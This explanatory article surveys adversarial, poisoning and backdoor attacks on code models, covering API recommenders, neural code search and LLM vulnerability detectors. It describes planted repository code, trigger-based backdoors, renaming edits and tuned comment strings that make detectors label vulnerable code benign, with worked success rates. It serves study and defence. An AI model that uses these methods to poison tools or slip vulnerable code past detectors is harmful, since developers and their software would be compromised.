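# Adversarial and Poisoning Attacks on API Recommenders, Code Search and Other Code Models

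## What code search engines and API recommenders do, and where they can be attacked

Adversarial and poisoning attacks on code models are attempts to make programming tools suggest bad code or code the attacker has chosen. A code model is any learned system that takes source code as input or produces it as output. The term covers simple programs that count which function calls occur together, search engines that find code for a plain-language question, and the large language models behind coding assistants. Most of them learn from or search public repositories, which are project folders that programmers publish on sites such as GitHub. Anyone can publish there, so an attacker may be able to influence these tools without breaking into any system.

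A library is ready-made code that other programs use, for instance to parse dates or query a database. Its application programming interface, or API, is the part that those programs can access. *Recommending API Function Calls and Code Snippets to Support Software Development* (Nguyen, Di Rocco and colleagues, 2021) defines an API in an object-oriented language as a set of public types, each with its public methods and fields; their implementation is hidden. A programmer has to call the right methods in the right order, but official documentation often describes the methods without showing a realistic example of their use. Much of the software discussed here is meant to fill that gap.

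### How the tools work

Pattern miners are the easiest to understand. *Parameter-Free Probabilistic API Mining across GitHub* (Fowkes and Sutton, 2015) gives the example of Java programs that connect to Twitter through the library twitter4j. Each program creates a configuration builder, sets a key, sets a secret, builds the configuration, creates a factory and gets a connection object from the factory. One program also turns on encryption partway through, and another adds access tokens. A miner reduces every method in every project to the ordered list of library calls it makes, then searches those lists for sequences that recur, even if other calls come between them. In this example, it finds the six shared calls as a pattern and leaves out the extra ones.

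Miners use different definitions of a pattern. MAPO, the earliest, groups similar call lists, takes the most frequent sequences in each group and ranks them by their similarity to the developer's current code. Fowkes and Sutton object that two common calls will often appear together by chance. Their own miner, PAM, instead searches for the set of patterns that makes the observed call lists most probable. They ran it on 54,911 methods from 967 projects. Both miners derive patterns from how other people's programs use the library, and an outsider can write such programs.

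Another type of API recommender looks for projects similar to the developer's own. FOCUS, built by Nguyen and colleagues, adapts the technique online shops use to suggest products that similar customers bought. It treats the method the developer is writing as the customer, API calls as the products, and the project as the context. For each project, FOCUS builds a table with one row per method and one column per API call, with a 1 where the method makes the call and a 0 where it does not.

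FOCUS compares projects by giving each call a weight *f* × log(|P|/*a*), where *f* is the number of times the project makes the call, |P| the number of projects and *a* the number of projects that use the call. A call that all projects make has weight zero, so two projects count as similar when they share unusual calls. FOCUS then compares individual methods by dividing the number of calls they share by the number of distinct calls across both. Suppose the developer has written a method that calls `open` and `read`. A method elsewhere that calls `open`, `read` and `close` shares two of three calls, so it scores 2/3. A method that calls `connect` and `send` scores 0. FOCUS fills the empty cells in the developer's row by averaging the rows of the most similar methods, weighted by these scores, which puts `close` at the top of the list.

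An outsider can therefore try to create a project that the recommender will treat as similar to the developer's. In *Adversarial Attacks to API Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Di Sipio and colleagues tested three recommenders and found that none was immune to malicious data. Library recommenders, which suggest whole third-party libraries, can rely on the same comparison between projects.

Neural code search deals with a different difficulty: the words of a question and the words of the code that answers it often have little in common. A programmer who types "read JSON data" may need a function named `deserialize_JSON_obj_from_stream`. Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, trained two encoders, one for natural language and one for code, each of which turns its input into a vector of 128 numbers. They wanted a description and its matching function to land close together.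 With *N* pairs of code *c* and description *d*, and encoders *E_c* and *E_q*, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(E_c(c_i)^\top E_q(d_i))}{\sum_j \exp(E_c(c_j)^\top E_q(d_i))}$$

The product in the numerator is the similarity score of the true pair, and the denominator adds up the description's scores with all the candidate snippets. With three candidates and equal scores, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is about 1.10. If the true snippet scores 2 and the other two score 0, the fraction rises to about 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24. The formula doesn't measure whether the code is safe or the description is accurate.

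*Evaluating Semantic and Quality-Aware Retrieval for Source Code Repositories* (2026) explains that using two encoders is practical because the operator can compute all the code vectors in advance and store them in a search index, the collection from which the system picks its results, so only the query needs encoding when it arrives. Large systems often add a second stage, in which a slower model reads the query and each shortlisted snippet together and reorders the list. *Recall Before Rerank* (2026) points out that a snippet that misses the shortlist cannot return later. An attacker therefore has to get past the fast encoder first.

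Keyword search is still in use. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared vector search with BM25, a standard formula that ranks files by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. On curated queries, vector search led by 0.121 on a ranking score from 0 to 1. The lead shrank to 0.034 when BM25 could index whole files instead of short chunks, and it disappeared when a language model first added likely function and file names to the query. These tests covered search within one repository at a time, not across all public code. Still, coding agents often do well with `grep`, a plain text-matching command. A keyword ranker has no learned vectors to corrupt, but whoever publishes a file can influence its ranking by choosing the words in it.

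Code completion and generation use a language model trained on a large body of code to predict the next token (a word or word fragment), so they need no stored snippets. After `with open(path) as`, the model may propose `f:`. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model, which was trained on open-source code from GitHub. What such a model learned from a bad file remains in its weights even after the file's owner deletes it.

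The weights also go out of date. *Completion by Comprehension* (2025) notes that a model with no access to new information after training will lack current API usage, information about third-party libraries, and private knowledge held in a repository. Retrieval-augmented code generation supplies this information when the model is used. For example, when a developer asks for a function that uploads a file with a library released last month, a retriever fetches the library's documentation and two usage examples from a search index, and the language model uses them to write the function. In the notation of *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the retriever selects context *C* = *M_r*(*q*) for a request *q*, and the generator produces *y* = *M_g*(*q*, *C*). According to the same paper, the two steps now often alternate, as an agent searches, edits, runs the result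 and searches again. An outsider may be able to plant material in the index just by publishing it if the index includes public documentation and code, but must first get code accepted into the developer's own repository if the index holds only that.

### One snippet, from repository to finished program

OAuthLib, a Python library for login authorisation, once had a flaw in how it checked whether a web address (a URI) was valid. The pattern for recognising one type of address was too loose, and a malicious address could make an application that relied on it stop responding. Version 3.2.1 fixed the check. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the old code to show how an attacker might spread this kind of flaw.

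Suppose the attacker begins by copying the old function into a public repository. The attacker chooses everything there, including the code, the names of functions and variables, the comments, the documentation, and the number of copies.

Next, someone assembles training data. Husain and colleagues took GitHub projects that were not forks (copies of other projects), that at least one other project used, and whose licence allowed redistribution. They then dropped very short functions, functions with almost no documentation, and near-duplicates. These rules serve quality and licensing, but they also make an attack somewhat harder, because copies of a function count only once and another project has to depend on the attacker's, though the attacker could write that other project too. If the attacker's function passes, it enters the training set paired with its documentation, which the attacker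 also wrote. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a small part of this data but takes no part in the training itself and does not know the model's design.

The search index is separate from the training data, so it can contain snippets the encoder was never trained on. Husain and colleagues trained on about 2 million documented functions but indexed all of their roughly 6 million functions. An outsider can add entries to such an index by publishing more code, or change existing entries by editing code already published, but the operator's encoder still produces the vectors.

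Then a developer searches for "return whether the given URI is valid". The attacker can't control this query or the ranking program, but can guess which words developers use often. Sun and colleagues altered training pairs so that the model associated "URI" with a small fragment in function or variable names, and they added that fragment to a name in the flawed function. The function then ranked first in the results, up from thirteenth with an untampered model.

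In the last step, the developer decides whether to use the code, and the attacker can influence that decision only through how the code looks. The function does what the query asks and appears among ordinary results that the developer has reason to trust. Some of the programmers who judged search results for Husain and colleagues found it helpful to open the link to a snippet's origin, where a wary reader might notice something odd. Code that a language model writes from its weights has no single origin to open. If the developer later publishes the finished program, the flaw returns to a public repository as part of a different project and may be collected again as training data.

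### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker controls

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage at which they occur. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model err. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. To use a backdoor planted through training data, the attacker must act at both stages, first teaching the model the trigger and later including it in an input. If the model searches a collection, the attacker can instead plant material there and leave the model unchanged.

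| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker controls | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | After training | An input to the finished model | None; the model errs on that input |
| Data poisoning | Before or during training | Part of the training data | Its learned behaviour changes |
| Backdoor planted through data | Before or during training, then again in use | Part of the training data, and later the trigger | It behaves normally until the trigger appears |
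| Planted index entry | Usually after training | Part of the search index | None; the system retrieves the planted text |

These distinctions are sometimes unclear in code tools. FOCUS consults other people's projects each time it makes a recommendation, so its training data is also its search collection, and a poisoned project can take effect without retraining a neural network. In the OAuthLib case, the trigger was in the snippet, but the attack worked when an innocent user's query contained the target word. The trigger was a harmless fragment of a name attached to code that was already vulnerable, so a reviewer who examined the trigger itself for a security bug would find none.

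Attackers also differ in their goals. Some want to degrade a tool, so that an API recommender returns irrelevant calls or a search engine ranks the right answers low. Others want to promote one chosen item, such as a vulnerable function, a particular library or an insecure way of calling an API. NIST similarly distinguishes availability attacks, which disrupt people's access to a working service, from integrity attacks, which change its output to serve the attacker's objective. Chen and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which aim for an answer the attacker has chosen.

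Promotion is the more worrying aim for code because it depends on the tool still answering nearly every query well. Developers would abandon a search engine that returned rubbish, so the attack works only while they continue to use and trust the tool. Promotion is also hard to see in overall accuracy, because moving one snippet from thirteenth place to first pushes the twelve above it down by only one place each, and only for queries that contain the target word.

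### Insecure suggestions without an attacker

Code models repeat insecure code even when nobody has attacked them. The programmers who judged results for Husain and colleagues noticed bad security practices in functions from reasonably popular projects, though nobody had tampered with the collection. Better models still often produce insecure code without an attacker. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier coding agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models and 68% for the best recent one. Veracode, which sells code-security testing, used different tasks, so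 the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

NIST's account of attacks excludes ordinary flaws like these. An attack requires somebody to have changed the data, the index or the input on purpose, and a vulnerable suggestion alone does not show that anyone did. Vulnerable suggestions are already common, which makes an attacker's somewhat harder to notice. Existing flaws also save the attacker work. The OAuthLib flaw was already there, and only its position in the results had to change. To measure an attack, an experimenter has to run the same tool on the same queries with and without the attacker's material and compare the results. The clean model also returned the flawed OAuthLib function, so the evidence of the attack is the function's move from thirteenth place to first.

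## Changing a program's text without changing what it does

Suppose a contributor wants to get a vulnerable function into a project that screens new code with a learned vulnerability detector. The contributor can keep the flaw and change only the function's text, for example by renaming a variable or adding a line that does nothing. If the detector flagged the original function but labels the edited one safe, the edited function is an adversarial example.

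A behaviour-preserving change edits a program's text without changing what the program does. *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a strict definition, under which the edited program must obey the rules of the language and produce the same output as the original on every legal input.

### Three edits to one function

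This Python function adds up a list of prices:

```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    return s
```

An attacker could rename `prices` to `users`, add a variable `temp` that no later line reads, or rewrite the `for` loop as a `while` loop that counts positions. With all three edits, the function becomes:

```python
def total(users):
    temp = 0
    s = 0
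    i = 0
    while i < len(users):
        s = s + users[i]
        i = i + 1
    return s
```

Both versions return 12 for `[3, 4, 5]` and give the same result for every other list of numbers. The original can also add up numbers from a generator, but the second version raises an error because a generator has no length. The call `total(prices=[3, 4, 5])` also raises an error in the second version, because the parameter has a new name. Whether an edit preserves behaviour therefore depends on which inputs count as legal and on how the rest of the program calls the function.

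The attacker's problem has a compact form. Let Δ(*x*) be the set of programs that the allowed edits can produce from program *x*, *f* the model and *y* the correct answer. The loss *J* grows as the model gives less probability to the answer named in it. An attacker who wants any wrong answer looks for

$$\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} J(f(x'), y)$$

An attacker who wants a particular answer *y_bad* instead looks for an *x′* in Δ(*x*) with *f*(*x′*) = *y_bad*, usually by minimizing *J*(*f*(*x′*), *y_bad*). A common loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the answer in *J*'s second argument. If a detector gives the correct label "vulnerable" a probability of 0.9, the loss for that label is 0.11. If the probability drops to 0.2, the loss rises to 1.61. A detector with two labels changes its answer once the correct label's probability falls below 0.5, so the attacker can stop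 at the first edit that achieves this, without maximizing the loss.

### Finding the right edit

An attacker can't try every edit, because a function with ten variables and 5,000 possible names for each has about 10³⁷ combinations. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, used gradients to narrow the search. Training a neural network involves calculating how the loss would change with each of the network's weights, then adjusting the weights. Yefet et al. kept the weights fixed and calculated how the loss would change with a variable's name.

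A name can't change by a small amount as the brightness of a pixel can. They therefore represented it as a list of numbers with one position for each name in the model's vocabulary: 1 for the current name and 0 for all the others. One step of the attack is

$$v' = \bar{v} - \eta \, \nabla_{\bar{v}} J(\theta, x, y_{bad})$$

where *v̄* is that list, θ the fixed weights and η the step size. Say the vocabulary holds four names, the current one is first, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, −3). With η = 1, the list changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.5, −0.2, −0.1, 3). The fourth name has the largest value, so the attacker substitutes it throughout the function and runs the model. The gradient is only an estimate, and if the answer hasn't changed as intended, the attacker takes another step from the new name.

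Yefet and colleagues tested such edits on code2vec, a model that suggests a name for a Java method from the code inside it. For one sorting method, code2vec correctly suggested `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. After the variable `array` was renamed to `ttypes`, it suggested `contains` with a probability of 99.97%. Across methods that code2vec had originally named correctly, renaming one variable caused a wrong answer 94% of the time, and adding one unused variable did so 78% of the time. Even random new names caused a wrong answer 66% of the time, so much of the weakness came from code2vec's heavy reliance on names. Getting the model to suggest a specific wrong name was harder. Over ten target names, renaming succeeded about 39% of the time on average, with a range from 17% to 90%. Yefet and colleagues also expected that developers could use such edits to make their own library rank higher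 in neural code search.

Gradients require the model's weights, or those of a similar model. Zhang and colleagues' attack, MHM, needs only the model's answers and their probabilities. It picks a name declared in the program and a replacement, both at random, and then decides whether to keep the change. If *C*(*x*)[*y*] is the probability that the model gives the correct class, MHM accepts the new program *x′* with probability

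$$\min\left\{1, \frac{1 - C(x')[y]}{1 - C(x)[y]}\right\}$$

If a renaming lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.8, the fraction is 0.2/0.1 = 2 and MHM always accepts it. If the renaming raises the probability to 0.95, the fraction is 0.5 and MHM accepts it half the time. Occasionally accepting a worse renaming helps the search leave a local optimum.

Zhang and colleagues attacked two models that sort C and C++ programs by which of 104 programming problems they solve. MHM made the first model misclassify 71.3% of 1,000 programs that had been classified correctly, and the second 92.1%, even though the second was 98.2% accurate on unaltered programs. In one example, MHM replaced `sushu`, romanized Chinese for "prime number", which was a strong clue to the problem. Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack designed for ordinary language, which swaps words without regard to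 programming rules. It misled the first model 92.5% of the time, but only 11.1% of those altered programs were still valid code.

### Names that a reviewer would accept

MHM's random names can look absurd. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) shows a C function that checks whether a buffer is empty. MHM renamed its parameter `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The program still runs correctly, but a reviewer would probably object to the name. The paper cites an earlier finding that 21.7% of patches rejected in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects had bad names or broke coding conventions, and it argues that an adversarial example should also look natural to a human reader.

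Their attack, ALERT, renamed `buffer` to `queue`. To find such names, it hides the original and has CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, predict replacements. ALERT keeps the 30 candidates whose vectors are closest to the original name's. It then measures how much the attacked model's probability for the correct answer falls when each variable is hidden, adds this up over the variable's occurrences, and starts with the variable with the highest total. If replacing variables one after another fails, ALERT tries combinations of replacements with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best attempts. Four programmers rated the new names in 100 short functions from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). ALERT's names averaged 3.95, and MHM's about 2.

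Yang and colleagues tested ALERT on vulnerability detection with functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, two open-source C projects. ALERT changed the answer for 53.62% of the functions that a detector built on CodeBERT had classified correctly, and for 76.95% with a detector built on its successor, GraphCodeBERT. On clone detection, where a model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, the figures were 27.79% for CodeBERT and 7.96% for GraphCodeBERT.

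The vulnerability figures need some caution because both detectors were right only about 64% of the time before the attack, compared with about 97% for the clone detectors. A detector that is often wrong probably makes many of its correct decisions by a narrow margin, so a small change can reverse them. Any reversal also counted as a success, including a safe function being labelled vulnerable, so the figures don't show that half of all vulnerable functions could escape detection.

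*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) supports that caution. It tested five attacks against CodeBERT and two other pre-trained models on vulnerability detection, clone detection and code summarization. This time, ALERT succeeded on only 4.23% of CodeBERT's vulnerability decisions. The detector was 98.70% accurate, but on a Java test suite instead of real C projects. Because the language and dataset also changed, we can't attribute the whole gap to accuracy, but it shows that a single success rate reveals little about an attack. The averages over all three models and tasks were as follows:

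| Attack | How it edits the program | Average success | Average queries to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random names, kept or rejected by the sampling rule | 57.8% | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | Random names, starting with the most influential | 38.8% | 213 |
| ACCENT | Names whose vectors are close to the original's | 36.4% | 160 |
| ALERT | Names that fit the surrounding code | 20.3% | 1,946 |
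| StyleTransfer | Rewritten loops and branches, unused code, added log statements | 12.1% | 446 |

The random-name attacks, MHM and WIR-Random, were the most successful but produced the least natural code. Du and colleagues suggest that strange names may work because similar names were rare in the models' training data. Because the code looks unnatural, an attacker who has to get past a human reviewer as well as a model has a harder task than MHM's success rate suggests. MHM also made about 1,600 queries per program, which the operator of an online service might notice.

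### Tests on large language models

Large language models still depend on names to understand code. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in Python classes and asked four models to summarize the code. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognized one program as the game Minesweeper, but after the names were replaced, it described the code line by line and never mentioned a game. Scores fell much less on solutions to competition problems, where most variables already have names like `a` and `n`. GPT-4o also judged the summaries, so the exact scores are less reliable than the finding of a large drop.

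Uninformative names also lowered accuracy in a preliminary test of predicting a program's output, though it is less obvious why names should matter for this task. The share of correct first answers fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on the classes and from 85.4% to 71.2% on the competition problems. Le and colleagues think that familiar names help models recall programs they have memorized. Uninformative names may also make code harder to follow, as they do for people.

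These renamings removed information, but nobody had tuned them to cause a particular error. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) tuned their changes to the code. They collected 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions and used gradients from a freely available model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, to find character strings that pushed its answer towards "benign". They placed these strings in variable names, comments, branches that never run, and two kinds of inactive preprocessor text (instructions to the C compiler that have no effect on the finished program). They then used the same strings on other models.

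GPT-4o had detected 46% of the vulnerable functions. For 87% of those, at least one of the five edits changed its answer to "benign". The success rate for GPT-5-mini was 44%. Renaming alone succeeded 31% of the time against GPT-4o and 11% against GPT-5-mini, while text in a disabled preprocessor block succeeded 72% and 28% of the time. Random text in a comment succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a tuned string under the same conditions. Many of the tuned strings look unnatural, so a style checker or a human reviewer might catch them.

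GPT-5-mini's better result may come partly from a bias towards answering "vulnerable", and not entirely from a better understanding of code. It called 54% of harmless functions vulnerable, and a detector with such a strong bias is harder to trick into calling vulnerable code safe. The model dates from August 2025, so its result is a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

In other tests, the damage varied between models and kinds of edit. *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) found little correlation between accuracy on unaltered code and resistance to attack across six large language models and one smaller model. When *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested equivalent rewritings of branches, loops and comparisons, the small model UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average. On one dataset, the detector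 in *LLMxCPG* (2025) even found more of the vulnerable functions after behaviour-preserving edits, though it also raised more false alarms.

### Where the definition becomes difficult

Le and colleagues give the example of a function named `compute_max` that adds numbers. The false name doesn't change what the function does, so it passes Zhang and colleagues' test, but it would still mislead a programmer who chose the function by its name. Chen and colleagues define an adversarial change more loosely, as one that doesn't significantly alter the meaning of the input, and a misleading name arguably doesn't meet that definition.

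The difference matters most for summarization. If a function named `compute_max` doesn't find a maximum but a model says it does, the model has repeated a false statement by the code's author, as a hurried human reader might. In Du and colleagues' tests, changing only the method's name and parameters ruined up to 89% of CodeBERT's summaries. Some of those failures occur because the model relies on names, as people also do. That doesn't excuse similar failures in a vulnerability detector, because renaming variables doesn't affect whether a length check is missing.

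Misleading names can also carry over when a model rewrites code. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes a case study in which Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it turned deliberately scrambled code back into readable code. Those names could mislead the next reader.

Comments seem safer to change because compilers normally ignore them, but in Go a specially formatted comment can determine whether the compiler includes a file. A comment can also contain text aimed at the model. When Sun, Oprea and Wong put the answer they wanted in a comment, in the format the detector was supposed to use, the attack succeeded 55% to 99% of the time. They reported this result separately because the attack exploits how a model follows a format rather than how well it understands code.

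Some edits preserve behaviour only if "behaviour" is defined narrowly. Du and colleagues' StyleTransfer can add a log statement, which writes something the original program did not. It can also add a block that catches errors, which may keep a program running where the original would have stopped. Even if its output is identical, a rewritten password check might take longer for a nearly correct password and so leak information.

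No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program *P* finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Suppose one program runs *P* with its output hidden and then prints 1, and another prints 1 immediately. The two behave alike exactly when *P* finishes, so comparing them would give the answer. This limit hardly hinders an attacker, who can use a few edits already known to preserve behavior. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to undo all such edits. Yefet and colleagues note that removing unused variables is easy, but no method can detect all code that will never run.

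Researchers therefore check equivalence in limited ways. Sun, Oprea and Wong checked whether a sample of their edited code still compiled, and 9.1% of the renamed functions in it did not. They did not claim to prove that the edited code ran identically. *Beyond True or False* (2026) used small, self-contained programs with known flaws, and two of its authors marked the lines that caused each flaw so that no edit would touch them. In real vulnerable software, automatic edits could have altered the vulnerability itself.

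An attacker has less freedom to change API names than variable names. In `json.loads(text)`, an attacker can rename `text`, but the library defines `loads`, so changing it breaks the call. The attacker could write `parse = json.loads` and then call `parse(text)`, but a tool that traces the name back to the library will still record the same call. Renaming variables therefore does little against an API recommender such as FOCUS, which compares projects by the library calls they make. To change its suggestions, an attacker has to add or change calls.

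## Poisoning recommenders of API calls and libraries

An attacker who wants an API recommender to suggest a particular call can publish projects that make that call. The number of projects needed depends on how the recommender chooses its suggestions, and we can calculate it exactly for the simplest kind of pattern miner.

### A worked example

Take an imaginary miner that keeps any pattern found in at least a share *s* of its projects. None of the *n* honest projects contains the attacker's pattern, so the attacker adds *k* fake projects that all contain it. The miner now has *n* + *k* projects and keeps the pattern if

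$$\frac{k}{n+k} \ge s, \quad \text{which means} \quad k \ge \frac{sn}{1-s}$$

With 1,000 honest projects and a threshold of 2%, the right-hand side is 20.4, so the attacker needs 21 fake projects. Twenty would fall just short, because 20 out of 1,020 is 1.96%.

An attacker needs fewer fake projects to promote an insecure pattern that some programmers already use. If *h* honest projects contain the pattern, the attacker needs (*sn* − *h*)/(1 − *s*) fake ones. With *h* = 15, that is 6 fake projects instead of 21.

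An attacker needs more fake projects to poison a larger collection, and with 100,000 honest projects would need 2,041. A larger collection gives no protection if the miner's threshold is a fixed number of projects instead of a share. If 20 projects are enough to establish a pattern, they are enough in a collection of any size. Some experiments on poisoning language models have similarly found that a roughly fixed number of bad documents can suffice.

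A pattern that passes the threshold enters the miner's collection, but the miner may still rank it too low for a developer to see. Real recommenders also use more complicated rules than this one, so researchers have to test them.

### Fake calls in Android apps

Nguyen and colleagues ran such a test in *Adversarial Attacks to API Recommender Systems*. Co-author Di Sipio describes it in detail in the doctoral thesis *Conceptualization and Development of ML-based Recommender Systems for Software Engineering*.

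The team first checked whether anyone had already studied the problem. They ran a keyword search on the titles and abstracts of 7,076 papers that nine software engineering conferences and five journals published between 2016 and 2020. Recommendation came up in 506 papers and "adversarial" in 49, but no paper combined recommendation with either "adversarial" or "malicious". Other keyword combinations led to seven papers worth discussing. Most were about detecting Android malware, and none dealt with attacks on API recommenders.

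The search left out security conferences, so it may have missed related work published there. But it does show that the people who built these tools had paid little attention to the risk. The lecture slides *GenAI and AI Agents in Software Engineering* (Nguyen, 2025) still describe the problem as not adequately studied, but they rely on the 2021 search rather than a new one.

The team then examined nine recommenders of API calls and code snippets. They judged all nine vulnerable to poisoning, because each learns from sources that outsiders can change and most choose suggestions by similarity or by grouping similar code. They tested three whose code was available: PAM, FOCUS and UP-Miner, a 2013 miner that finds recurring call sequences and groups them into patterns.

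The experiment used 2,600 Android apps for FOCUS and 500 for UP-Miner and PAM, which couldn't process that many. The researchers chose 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the apps at random and inserted one or two fake calls into 40%, 50% or 60% of the methods in each. To avoid harming real systems, they put the fake calls into data already extracted from the apps and published nothing. They divided the apps into ten parts and tested each recommender on each part after training it on the other nine.

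Their measure was the hit ratio, the share of tested apps for which a fake call appeared among the first *N* suggestions. A recommender that learns only from existing projects can't suggest a made-up call that none of them contains, so without the attack the hit ratio would be zero. The following hit ratios are for one fake call inserted into half of the methods in each poisoned app:

| Recommender | Suggestions counted | 5% of apps poisoned | 10% | 15% | 20% |
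|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP-Miner | First 5 | 9.8% | 16.9% | 21.3% | 26.6% |
| UP-Miner | First 20 | 13.0% | 23.5% | 32.6% | 40.9% |
| PAM | First 5 | 4.8% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 19.8% |
| PAM | First 20 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| FOCUS | First 5 | 1.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| FOCUS | First 20 | 4.6% | 8.9% | 13.8% | 19.2% |

Chen and colleagues say in their survey that even with only 10% of apps poisoned, UP-Miner and PAM gave false calls to a considerable number of projects. But PAM's hit ratio is almost exactly the share of poisoned apps. With 20% poisoned, PAM suggested the fake call to 100 of the 500 apps, and 100 apps already contained it. Di Sipio doesn't say whether the tests included poisoned apps. If they did, PAM may have suggested the fake call only to apps that already used it, without spreading it to any others.

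The same doubt applies to most of the FOCUS results. The highest, with 20% of the apps poisoned and the fake call in 60% of their methods, was 20.3%. That is about 528 apps, only 8 more than the team had poisoned.

UP-Miner's results are more convincing. In the 20% case, about 204 apps received the fake call. At least 104 of the 400 clean apps must have been among them, since only 100 apps were poisoned. With 5% poisoned, the same calculation gives at least 40 of the 475 clean apps. Di Sipio writes that UP-Miner recommended fake calls to hundreds of projects at this lowest poisoning rate, but the two hit ratios quoted in that passage, 0.078 and 0.119, correspond to only about 39 and 60 apps.

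Adding a second fake call made UP-Miner much less likely to put the attack near the top of its list. With 20% of apps poisoned, the hit ratio fell from 26.6% to 3.2% for the first five suggestions, but only from 40.9% to 33.6% for the first 20. A developer who reads only the first few suggestions would therefore rarely have seen the two-call attack. Di Sipio calls the results for one and two calls comparable, which is fair only for long lists.

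The team released its data and tools so that others could check the work. Despite its title, *A Replication of Adversarial Attacks to API Recommender Systems* (2021) is the team's own guide to repeating the experiments, not an independent replication.

### Why the three recommenders gave way

UP-Miner looks for frequent sequences of API calls, so an attacker can plant a sequence by repeating it in enough methods. Suppose ten honest methods call `open` and then `read`, and five poisoned methods call `open`, `read` and a fake function. If five occurrences are enough for a pattern, the miner records that the fake call sometimes follows `read`, and it can then suggest the fake call to any developer who has written `open` and `read`.

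PAM's method guards against mistaking coincidences for patterns, but the attacker's calls don't appear together by chance. A model that includes a pattern for them fits the data better than one in which hundreds of repetitions are separate coincidences. Two fake calls that always occur together can form a single pattern, which is probably why adding the second call made almost no difference to PAM's results.

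To influence FOCUS, the attacker's methods have to resemble the developer's. In the earlier example, the developer's method called `open` and `read`, and it had a similarity of 2/3 to an honest method that also called `close`. If an attacker copies the honest method and adds a fake call, the copy has a similarity of 2/4. Suppose FOCUS then averages just these two methods, weighted by similarity. Both contain `close`, which scores 1. Only the copy contains the fake call, which scores

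$$\frac{1/2}{2/3 + 1/2} \approx 0.43$$

That puts the fake call second on the list. A second fake call would lower the copy's similarity to 2/5 and the score of each fake call to about 0.38. This fits the results, in which FOCUS was usually slightly less likely to suggest the fakes when there were two. A copied project also keeps the original's unusual calls, so FOCUS will match it with much the same projects as the original.

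The number of poisoned methods also matters, because FOCUS takes its suggestions from particular methods. With 10% of the apps poisoned, raising the share of poisoned methods from 40% to 60% increased FOCUS's hit ratio for the first five suggestions from 2.1% to 5.1%, while PAM's results hardly changed.

FOCUS was also the most accurate of the three on unpoisoned data. In their paper on FOCUS, Nguyen and colleagues report a best success rate of 92.10%, compared with 58.40% for PAM and 40.66% for UP-Miner. They explain that UP-Miner and PAM recommend calls that are common across many snippets, while FOCUS looks for calls that suit the developer's context. An attacker can't reach every FOCUS user just by making a call common, but one who knows what kind of project to target can copy projects of that kind.

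### Why a snippet can do more harm than a call

FOCUS can return code snippets as well as the names of calls. Di Sipio describes a Java program that seems to write a log message but damages the computer it runs on. The harm comes from the data the program passes to `write`, an ordinary method in Java's standard library. A recommender that suggests only calls would list `write` and leave the developer to supply the data, but a snippet includes the harmful data, so the attack succeeds if the developer pastes and runs it.

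An attacker can also hide the harmful code in a library, behind a method with an innocent name. A single suggested call is then enough to do the damage, but the developer has to install the attacker's library first.

Each successful attack on FOCUS could therefore do more harm, although successes were less common. With 20% of apps poisoned, the fake call was among UP-Miner's first five suggestions about four times as often as among FOCUS's. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a fake call suggested by FOCUS would have to be about four times as likely to cause damage as one suggested by UP-Miner for the risks to be equal. Nobody has measured that likelihood. The team added fake calls to extracted data, so the experiment didn't show whether FOCUS would return a harmful snippet or whether a developer would use it.

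### Fake projects that recommend a library

Before the API study, the same group attacked two library recommenders in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Nguyen, Ruscio and colleagues, 2021). One was LibRec, which they describe as the first library recommender, and the other was CrossRec, a newer system that several of them had helped build. Like FOCUS, both draw their suggestions from similar projects.

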